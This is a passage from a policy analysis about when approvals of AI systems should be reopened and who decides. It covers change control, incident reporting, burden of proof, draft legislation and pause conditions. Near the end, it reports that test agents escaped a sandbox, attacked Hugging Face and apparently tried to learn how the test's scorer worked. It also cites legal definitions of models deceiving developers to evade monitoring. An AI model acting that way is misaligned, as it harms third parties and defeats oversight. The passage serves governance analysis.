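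In another example, a surgical robot stops when its position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. To reduce false alarms, the manufacturer lets the instrument move further before the robot stops. The manufacturer concludes from its own analysis that the wider tolerance is safe, but it still has to file because it has altered a safeguard against serious harm. If the device test applied to Google's alert thresholds, an outside regulator would review any decision to raise one before it took effect.

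The FDA can also approve changes in advance. Under *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer of an AI-enabled device can include in its application a plan that describes the intended modifications, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they will have. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without filing again.

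If the hospital's developer had described the records tool in such a plan, along with a test for mix-ups between patients, it could add the tool as soon as the tool passed. This rewards developers for planning changes early and makes the review trigger clearer, since anything outside the plan goes back to the general test. The plan has to be specific, though. A plan to "add tools that improve performance" would cover almost anything the developer wanted, much as the Oregon statement covered "all spotted owls".

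### The EU AI Act: "substantial modification"

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed.

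For most listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment, so it also judges its own changes. Where the Act requires an independent assessor (a "notified body"), the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether the change needs a new assessment. This is the only one of the four regimes in which someone other than the party making the change may make the first decision.

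The Act's preamble lists a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. It exempts changes that result from a system learning in use, if the provider planned and assessed them in advance. Article 96 requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying the definition.

Emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the hospital's model would be covered. Adding the records tool doesn't change the model's purpose, so the remaining question is whether it affects compliance. Old records might make the rankings more accurate, or mislead the model with out-of-date diagnoses. The tool also affects human oversight, because a nurse who has no time to open the records can't properly check a suggestion that relies on them. The developer would probably need a new assessment unless the first one had covered the tool. But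 a developer that wanted to avoid one could argue that the system still met every requirement, and the definition doesn't make clear how large an effect on compliance has to be to count.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for when a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider. The modification has to use more than a third of the original training compute. Adding a tool uses no training compute, so the hospital's change would not reach this threshold.

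The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until someone significantly changes its design. This could give developers a reason to delay improvements, including ones that would make the system safer.

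### Environmental review: significant new information

The National Environmental Policy Act requires US agencies to study the effects of major projects before going ahead. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court explained when an agency must add to a finished study. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon. Opponents had obtained a memo in which state biologists predicted more harm to fish, and a soil survey that suggested muddier water downstream.

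The Court held that an agency must supplement its study if work remains to be done and new information shows that this work will have significant effects "not already considered". It doesn't have to do this every time new information appears, because then it would never finish anything. The agency has to examine the information carefully and decide for itself, and judges overturn the decision only if it is arbitrary. The Corps had consulted outside experts and explained why it didn't find the documents significant, so it won.

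The advantage of this test over the other three is that it can trigger a re-review even when nobody has changed the project. If a researcher published a way to make the hospital's model ignore the nurse's notes, a trigger based only on the developer's own modifications would not start a re-review. The endangered-species regulations list new information as one of the grounds for a new review for much the same reason.

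The requirement that work remain to be done is a serious limitation. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Court held that an agency had no duty to supplement its study of a land-use plan, because approving the plan had completed the action. Someone could likewise argue that a decision to release an AI model is complete on the day of release. Drafters can prevent this by writing the approval to permit the model's continued operation, not just its launch.

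The White House's Council on Environmental Quality rescinded its government-wide rules on supplements in 2025, so agencies now rely on the statute, court decisions and their own procedures.

### When does an incident reopen an assessment?

An incident trigger doesn't depend on predicting which changes matter, so it can reveal a danger that nobody anticipated, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Lawmakers have also concentrated on making developers report incidents rather than reassess the model, and a developer can file a complete report on time while leaving the model running as before.

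| Rules | First report due | Does the developer have to reassess the model? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, if the incident materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | 2 August 2025 for the underlying duties; 2 August 2026 for enforcement |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | 1 January 2026 |
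| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Only if the developer's own framework requires it | 1 January 2027 |

The EU code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Once a company learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. If the incident remains unresolved, the company must send updates at least every four weeks.

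Another part of the code sets out the duty to reassess. Before releasing a model, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must repeat the assessment and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The code's examples include giving the model new tools, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. Both changes and incidents can therefore trigger re-review, depending on how they affect the reasons for the original approval.

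California's law is narrower. It defines a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this results in death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

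Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have nothing to report under the first item until somebody was hurt, whereas the EU code would require a report within five days. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have qualified either, since it injured nobody. New York lawmakers amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's approach closely, but kept the shorter deadline.

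Both states leave the response largely to the developer, whose published framework must explain how it will handle critical safety incidents. California also requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model, and large developers must describe in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. A careful developer could use the FDA's questions, but if a framework said only "as appropriate", a regulator would have difficulty showing that the developer had missed a trigger.

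The number of near misses is usually a better trigger than the number of disasters. At the hospital, nurses might correct dozens of rankings based on the wrong patient's file before one of them missed a mistake. If the approval reopened after the third such correction, the developer could repair the tool before anyone was hurt. But staff have to record their corrections, and they may stop if each one brings an inquiry, so they shouldn't be punished for reporting them.

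### How often should someone look again?

A fixed date triggers re-review even if nobody has noticed a change or reported an incident. It is also hard to dispute whether six months have passed. Many laws and frameworks therefore use fixed intervals as a backstop.

Under the EU code, a company must send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip an update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. It must also review its whole safety framework at least once a year. In California, large developers review their frameworks every year and send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. But a company could review its framework every year, and even improve the wording of its thresholds, without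 retesting any of its deployed models.

Anthropic used to combine a date with a measure of change. Its September 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. The company finished one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months' worth of such improvements, using calendar time as a surrogate because it had no better way to estimate their effect.

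The two parts of that rule covered different speeds of progress. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, a fourfold gain takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would apply first. If progress doubled in speed, a fourfold gain would take 3.8 months, and the compute limit would trigger the review first. The six-month limit alone would leave the model unexamined for about two more months.

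Anthropic replaced this arrangement when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months and also promises to analyze any "significantly more capable" model. The reports are broader than the old tests because they assess safeguards as well as the model's abilities. But "significantly more capable" is harder for an outsider to check than a fourfold increase, even if Anthropic had good reasons to doubt what that increase meant.

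When reviews happen at fixed intervals, a danger that appears between them may not be assessed until the next one. If it is equally likely to appear at any point in a six-month cycle, the average delay is three months. Shorter intervals reduce the delay but leave less time for careful work, and a team that repeats the same tests every month may stop expecting to find anything. These are reasons to schedule short checks and do a full assessment if a check finds a change.

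The consequence of missing a review date matters as much as the interval between reviews. If the approval expires, the developer has to justify continuing, whereas if it only comes up for review, the developer can carry on while the review drags. US nuclear licences expire, but the current proposal would lengthen renewals from 20 years to 40, according to Nuclear News. Supporters point out that plants already follow approved programmes for managing ageing equipment. A similar argument would not work for AI models, whose users and tools change within months.

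### Can an approval name the assumptions that would undo it?

Changes, incidents and dates are indirect ways of checking whether the reasons for an approval still hold. Drafters can also write those reasons down and monitor them. The reasons usually go in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each claim in the safety case depends on assumptions, and the approval can specify what will happen if an assumption fails.

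UL 4600, a US safety standard for self-driving vehicles, calls for safety performance indicators, each of which compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. When the measurement crosses the threshold, the evidence no longer supports the claim, and the developer has to fix either the vehicle or the safety argument.

US environmental law contains a simpler version. Since 2023, an agency has been able to rely on the environmental study of a broad programme for five years, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. After five years, it can keep using the study only if it re-evaluates the analysis "and any underlying assumption".

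In the hospital's case, the argument for safety depends heavily on the nurse. A trigger could read:

> This approval assumes that nurses notice dangerous suggestions. Each month, the hospital's safety officer will put 50 dangerous rankings of invented patients into practice sessions. If nurses accept more than five of them, the hospital will stop showing the model's suggestions within a day and will not resume until the assessors have reviewed the approval.

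If nurses normally miss 5% of dangerous rankings, chance alone would set off this trigger in about 4% of months. If they began missing 20%, the trigger would have about a 95% chance of going off in the first month. Nobody has to measure what the model can do or work out what has gone wrong. Nurses might be missing more because the new tool relies on records they have no time to read, because the ward is busier, or because the model is right so often that they have stopped checking. The trigger responds to any of these, and all of them weaken the argument for safety. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is still about 37%, so the hospital might prefer to repeat the exercise within a few days before starting a full review.

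This approach works best for assumptions about people and procedures. It helps much less when a safety case assumes that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because monitoring that assumption means testing for the ability, with all the difficulties the trigger was meant to avoid. The developer can instead add a second argument that doesn't depend on the ability being absent, such as one based on limiting which systems the model can reach, and monitor that limit.

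Drafters also cannot monitor assumptions they haven't noticed. The hospital's assessors might list the nurse's attention and the accuracy of the records, but forget that they also assumed each patient would have only one file. Reviewers who had no part in writing the safety case are more likely to find such gaps, and a near miss often exposes one. Whenever a gap is found, the developer should add the missing assumption to the safety case, with its own monitor and consequence.

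## Who decides that a trigger has been met when the evidence is inconclusive?

The developer usually decides. When the evidence is inconclusive, its decision depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof and what happens if nobody can meet it. One rule is that a capability threshold counts as reached only when someone has shown that the model has the capability. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, the developer instead treats the threshold as reached until the evidence rules that out.

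### What each rule costs when it is wrong

Both rules give the same answer when the tests are clear. When they aren't, each rule can go wrong in its own way:

| Rule | If the model has the capability | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reached only when shown | People use a dangerous model without stronger safeguards until someone proves the danger | Nothing is lost |
| Reached until excluded | The safeguards are in place in time | The company pays for safeguards nobody needed, and its filters block some harmless requests |

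Suppose the safeguards cost $200 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the model is dangerous. They are worth the money once the chance of danger exceeds 2% ($200 million divided by $10 billion). If the only response is to withdraw a product at a cost of $5 billion, the chance has to exceed 50%. A company can therefore reasonably take cheap precautions under the cannot-rule-out standard but want much stronger evidence before taking expensive ones. This calculation assumes that the safeguards work and that someone can estimate the chance of danger, which is often what the experts disagree about.

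The rules also give developers different incentives. If a threshold counts as met only when tests show it has been, a developer gains by testing less. Under the cannot-rule-out standard, safeguards stay in force if the developer skips the test. This gives the developer a reason to look for evidence, but also a reason to keep testing until it gets a reassuring result.

The cannot-rule-out standard has a more basic weakness. Karnofsky warned that testers may never be able to exclude a capability completely, in which case the standard, read literally, would put every model over every threshold and the label would be meaningless. The Ninth Circuit had a similar concern when it refused to require Arizona ranchers to prove that a fish was absent from their land. An AI developer has weaker grounds to object than the ranchers did, because it built the model, holds nearly all the evidence and can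 run more tests, but it still needs to know in advance how much evidence would be enough.

### Findings made as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stronger defences against weapons-related misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company's rule at the time required the higher standard if a model reached a capability threshold, or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that the model was "sufficiently far below" it.

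In its full report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 because Opus 4 had clearly outperformed the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests. Such a comparison shows that a model has moved closer to the threshold, but not where the threshold is. It would not have been enough under a rule that required proof of crossing the threshold.

Anthropic described applying the safeguards to Opus 4 as proactive, although the rule it quoted already required them because Anthropic had not determined that the model was below the threshold. The safeguards were also provisional, and Anthropic could remove or adjust them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. That makes a mistaken precaution less burdensome, but somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough to lift the safeguards, and Anthropic kept that decision too.

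OpenAI has made similar decisions as a precaution. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, as "High" in biology, and in February 2026 it treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity. Before the cybersecurity rating, it had been planning as though each new model could reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*. This presumption settles the burden of proof before the results arrive, so nobody has to argue for caution as a launch date approaches.

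OpenAI took 25 days to move from doubt about Astra to a finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, its highest threshold. OpenAI based this on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments, and gave no scores.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra had reached Critical. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, a program that runs code in web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it escaped the isolated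 area meant to contain malicious code and ran commands on the computer itself. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

This is much better evidence than a high test score, because the attacks worked. Yet the published evidence doesn't clearly satisfy either of the two routes to OpenAI's threshold. One route requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems "without human intervention". OpenAI described exploits in one browser and one operating system, found in expert-led assessments, and it paraphrased this route more loosely as working "without a person guiding each step". The other route requires a new kind of attack, carried out from start to finish with only a general goal, and OpenAI didn't specify how much direction the experts had given Astra. A sceptic who insisted on proof could have argued that the threshold was still unmet.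 Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had further evidence that it didn't publish or decided that these results were enough.

### What would it take to rule a capability out?

Developers have also found that some models were below a threshold. Anthropic determined that Sonnet 3.7 did not require ASL-3, though it warned that near-future models might. When it released Opus 4, it ruled out the need for protections above ASL-3. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached its upper chemical and biological threshold, which concerns replacing a leading specialist.

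The evidence for these findings is harder to judge. A developer that declares a threshold met can describe what the model did, as OpenAI did with the browser, but one that declares it unmet has to rely on what the model failed to do. In its August statement, OpenAI reported Sol's rating without the results behind it. OpenAI's September comparisons show Sol well behind Astra at writing exploits, but Astra is above the threshold, so Sol could be worse and still meet it.

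For Anthropic's upper threshold, assessors compare the model's answers with specialists'. A poor answer from the model is reassuring only if the testers gave it good tools, prompted it effectively and chose problems that resemble real ones.

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time would have only about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of failing 60 independent attempts in a row. If a model fails all 60, testers can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 5%. That might be enough to rule out the model as a replacement for an expert, who has to be right most of the time.

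Excluding success rates above 4% would not be enough for a cyberattack that someone can easily repeat. At 4%, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers would need about 3,000 straight failures to exclude a success rate above 0.1%, and that result would hold only for the tasks and tools they tested, and only if the model was trying to succeed.

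Google's early-warning alerts are a compromise on the burden of proof. Google's staff have to show that a model is safe only once it reaches an alert level that Google set beforehand. But the same staff judge how close the model is to the critical level, so people who have a model to release decide how to interpret an inconclusive result.

### Who else could decide?

The alternatives to the developer differ in how much they can see, how far they depend on the company, and what they can do with their conclusion:

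| Decider | Access | Dependence on the company | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own committee | All the evidence the company has | Complete | Can apply or lift safeguards at once |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Much of the company's internal work, within limits it sets | The company invites them | Can state a conclusion |
| Auditors required by law | Whatever the law or contract provides | The company often chooses and pays them | Can report a failure |
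| Government testers | The model, if the company submits it | Little | Can advise, and can block only if a law allows it |

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access an employee has (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). OpenAI promised to match this. When evidence is inconclusive, embedded evaluators have an advantage over people who read only a finished report, because they can find out that staff abandoned a worrying test halfway, or that the company's own researchers disagreed with the finding.

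The blogger Zvi praised the commitment but thinks the access has fallen short of the promise, because even a well-meaning company has commercial secrets. METR faced the same limit when Anthropic redacted its assessment. The company can also ignore an embedded evaluator who says that a threshold has been met, and it can end the arrangement because the commitment is voluntary.

Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits, so a developer can't simply send an auditor away. But auditors usually check whether a company followed its own procedures, and a company can follow them perfectly and still misjudge whether a term like "significantly" applies. The strictest state proposals failed, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the US think tank CSIS, found that the measures that became law are mostly modest and mirror what the industry already does.

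Government testers don't rely on the developer for income, and they may know things about weapons that companies are not allowed to know. In the United States, though, companies take part voluntarily. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that a June 2026 executive order asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised its testing framework by early August but had not published it when the article appeared in September. OpenAI submitted Astra and called the process productive, but neither side has to publish the results or disclose that a test took place. If the government found the evidence on a model inconclusive, the public might not learn what standard it had applied or whose view had prevailed.

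One bill in Congress would make testing compulsory. According to *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, a summary by the law firm King & Spalding, a developer that refused to give the National Security Agency access could be fined at least $100,000 for each day its model stayed on the market without the agency's guidance. At the minimum rate, a year of refusal would cost $36.5 million, which some large developers might pay.

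### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft puts the ideas of Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a set of policy proposals from June, into legal language. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework's rules would cover only companies that train very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

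The route to stopping a model, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and other reports describe it, has these steps:

1. An outside evaluator registered with the Commerce Department periodically assesses the developer and its models. The developer may pay the evaluator if the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. If the evaluator determines that a model poses an imminent risk of a listed kind, it must tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
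3. The department makes its own case to a federal judge in Washington. The risk has to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion of damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It also has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.
4. The judge decides whether to suspend the model. The order can cover internal use as well as public release.

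Under the draft bill, the model keeps running at every step if the evidence is inconclusive. An evaluator who suspects a danger but can't establish that it is imminent has nothing to report. The 72-hour period begins only when the assessment is complete, so it doesn't limit how long an evaluator can keep testing. The two-week limit for fence repairs in the Arizona grazing case had the same weakness. OpenAI's position on 7 August, that it could not rule out Critical, would probably not have supported a court order under the bill.

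Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The Supreme Court asked less of judges in the Elk Creek dam case, where it left the technical judgement to the agency's experts unless their decision was arbitrary. Under the draft, a judge with no training in biology would have to decide whether a model could help someone make a weapon, with experts on both sides and no instruction to prefer either.

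The judge would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the judge isn't required to consider the harm from leaving the model running. He is right about the wording, but a judge who had just found an imminent risk of 50 deaths would probably consider that harm anyway.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi argues that even the break-in at Hugging Face would not have reached the draft's threshold for harm. The draft addresses future risk, so the limited damage from one incident doesn't settle whether that threshold was met. But the department would have had to use evidence from that incident to persuade a judge that something far worse was about to happen.

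The evaluators may be the weakest part. Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, they certify themselves, and the Commerce Department can never set standards for them. Zvi reports in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Anthropic's June framework had proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that companies could not shop around for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

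A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would license evaluators and give officials broader power to stop a model. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Bullock still thinks Anthropic's draft is better in some respects, including the evaluators' access to information.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the draft by saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar for using it can't be so high that nobody ever does. He compared the procedure to emergency orders in workplace safety. Zvi replied that workplace regulators can get a temporary order without first notifying the company, and that the government should likewise stop a dangerous model first and argue afterwards.

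Cimino also said that the bill would leave the government's national security powers and export controls in place. If he is right, the bill might not have prevented the June order against Fable 5. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic attributed that suspension to export controls. The government could then choose between a court procedure with a very high burden of proof and an export order with no written condition. An official in a hurry would presumably choose the export order.

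The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, probably including Illinois's audit requirements. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after several days of criticism, Anthropic called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The company's position has since changed, with Amodei setting out new principles for legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators with "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

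### Should the developer keep the decision?

A developer can act faster than anyone else. OpenAI concluded one night, from tests run over the previous few days, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. A government department would be unlikely to draft its petition that quickly. The developer also knows the most about its model, including versions no outsider has seen. Anthropic and OpenAI have both declared thresholds met, or possibly met, on evidence that would not have satisfied a sceptic.

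There are also good reasons to fear letting the government decide. Bullock suggests that even someone who takes safety seriously might limit the government's power to shut models down, because a president who disliked a particular company could abuse that power. The Trump administration, for example, banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026 and forced it to suspend two models in June. The cannot-rule-out standard would make such abuse easier, because an official could always say that the evidence had not ruled out a danger.

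Commercial incentives weigh against letting the developer decide. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed how the industry should slow down. This concern holds even if Amodei is sincere. He has written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

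The developers' record of caution is also less reassuring than it looks, because most of those findings had few consequences for them. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready and released Opus 4 with them. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical in the same post in which it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. A company that decides both what its model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough loses little by conceding that the model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic declared its threshold for AI research met nearly four months after the date on which METR found it plausible that the models had crossed it. The public record also contains mostly cautious decisions, because a company that wrongly decides that a threshold has not been met has nothing to announce.

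These arguments apply to different decisions. Speed and inside knowledge are reasons to let a developer declare a trigger met. The commercial incentive is a reason not to let it declare, alone, that doubtful evidence clears its own model. The fear of abuse applies mainly to orders that would take a product off the market. A clause could separate them:

If the pre-agreed tests neither show nor rule out the capability, the threshold counts as reached and the stronger safeguards apply. The company may declare the threshold reached at any time. Only an evaluator the company did not choose may declare the capability ruled out, and that evaluator will publish the reasons within 30 days. The regulator can order the company to withdraw the model only after showing that the model probably has the capability.

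The system for assigning evaluators that Anthropic proposed in June could provide an evaluator the company did not choose. The draft bill leaves it out, but Cimino says Anthropic is still considering how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. The clause would still bias evaluators toward keeping safeguards, because they are less likely to be blamed for keeping unnecessary ones than for clearing a model that later helps someone make a weapon. An evaluator might therefore never clear anything, and the safeguards would become permanent regardless of the test results. Defining exclusion in the agreed tests, for example as 3,000 failed attempts with the best available tools, can reduce this problem. The evaluator would then only have to confirm that the company had run the tests properly and that the model had failed them.

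## What should happen once a trigger has been met?

The people who write a trigger should also specify what stops when someone declares it met, who may keep working, how long the stop lasts, and what evidence is needed to restart. If they leave these terms open, the organisation has to settle them during an emergency, while staff are waiting to get back to work.

### Do agencies do what their triggers require?

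The best evidence comes from US public land. Schultz and Nie reviewed court rulings on adaptive management, then examined six plans that used triggers. The cases covered all four federal land agencies and dealt with endangered species, other fish and wildlife, oil and gas, forests and rangeland. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011), an earlier version written for a Forest Service research station, described eight cases.

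All eight plans required an agency to do something once the trigger was met, but they differed in how much. Some contained detailed, legally binding commitments. Others had vague triggers that led only to a list of measures the agency might take. An agency with such a list can pick the mildest measure or keep discussing the options, and nobody can easily show that it has broken a promise. Nie and Schultz found that several factors affected whether outsiders could enforce a commitment, but that agencies could make their monitoring and responses binding if they chose to, which suggests that weak triggers are often a choice.

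They therefore recommend that agencies attach enforceable timelines to the responses and settle in advance who will design, carry out, interpret and pay for the monitoring.

Most of the plans also did little to help the agencies learn. An agency might see a bird population fall and restrict drilling without finding out why the birds had declined. If drilling wasn't the cause, the restriction won't stop the decline. The sage-grouse rule of acting first and investigating afterwards therefore works only if someone carries out the investigation.

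A handful of case studies can't show how often agencies act when a trigger is met. AI companies will probably act less often than agencies do, because a federal agency that ignores a binding commitment can end up in court, while most AI companies have made their promises only to the public.

### What stops, and until when?

The possible consequences run from a new assessment to the permanent withdrawal of a model. Each needs its own terms, and these are reasonable defaults:

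| Consequence | What stops | Who may continue | How long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New assessment | Nothing | Everyone | Until a fixed date, when the approval lapses if nobody has decided | A decision that the approval still holds |
| Restriction | One tool, purpose or group of users | Everyone the problem doesn't affect | Until the assessors decide | Evidence about the restricted function |
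| Halt to one training run or product | That run or product | Work with different safeguards | Until someone finds and repairs the cause | A test that recreates the failure |
| Halt to all similar work | Everything that relies on the failed safeguard | Isolated work, including safety research | Until the safeguard passes new tests | Tests by people who did not build the safeguard |
| Permanent withdrawal | The model | Nobody | For good | Nothing, though a successor can seek its own approval |

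A halt can end on a date or when the company meets a condition. A date is easy to check, but it may arrive before anyone has solved the problem. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, chose a condition when the company stopped some of its work in August 2026. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she told reporters that researchers would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. A condition is better than a date if nobody lowers the requirements during the halt.

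Schultz and Nie describe a "green-light" trigger, a signal that conditions are good enough to proceed. A restart condition is a green-light trigger, so it needs to be written as carefully as the condition that stopped the work. Companies often write restart conditions much more loosely. When OpenAI released Astra, it gave the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would widen access once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". Outsiders cannot check whether that condition has been met, just as the Arizona ranchers could not tell whether ecological conditions had improved.

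OpenAI stopped or held back work several times in 2026, and readers can use its published accounts to examine whether a written trigger had required each decision.

### The Hugging Face incident

The July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI had turned off the models' usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment for running risky code. The models used a software flaw to escape and reach the internet. METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked.

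The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It later explained that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. A trigger based on break-ins would therefore have been about a week late, however well it was worded.

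OpenAI then stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code and began letting individual jobs resume.

No published trigger had required OpenAI to pause, and the company decided to do so after it had seen the damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at Critical. OpenAI had not placed any model at Critical in July, and the agents had escaped during a test, not from a product. The framework based its limits on what a model could do, so it had no specific requirement for when a less capable model did real damage.

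OpenAI reviewed what its models had done earlier and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. None of the responses in the table includes this kind of notification. A trigger for incidents should specify who will notify the victims and by when, because they may have flaws to repair or stolen passwords to change.

### The August pause and the restart

When OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might have reached Critical, it also slowed the model's development. This is the clearest case of a written trigger leading to a stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework. But OpenAI acted slightly earlier than the wording required, because the framework applies to a model that "reaches" Critical and the company wasn't yet sure Astra had.

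The cause of the other August measures is harder to identify. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed, so this is the stage of training where agents are most likely to discover an unwelcome shortcut. In its post of 18 August, the company gave both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons. On the same day, according to Fortune (2026), it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Because there were two causes in the same month, nobody outside the company can tell whether the framework alone would have led to the longer hold.

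The framework also set no precise standard for restarting. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on whether they do, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI says it held back its larger runs while it "established higher bars" for the security of their training environment, so the company that wanted to restart set the standard for restarting during the pause. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, and announced the restart publicly four days later.

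OpenAI isolated risky jobs more strictly from the internet and from each other, and removed shared services that an agent might exploit. While the largest run was on hold, the company trained and tested on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, which is a sensible way to decide who may continue. The measures were expensive. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

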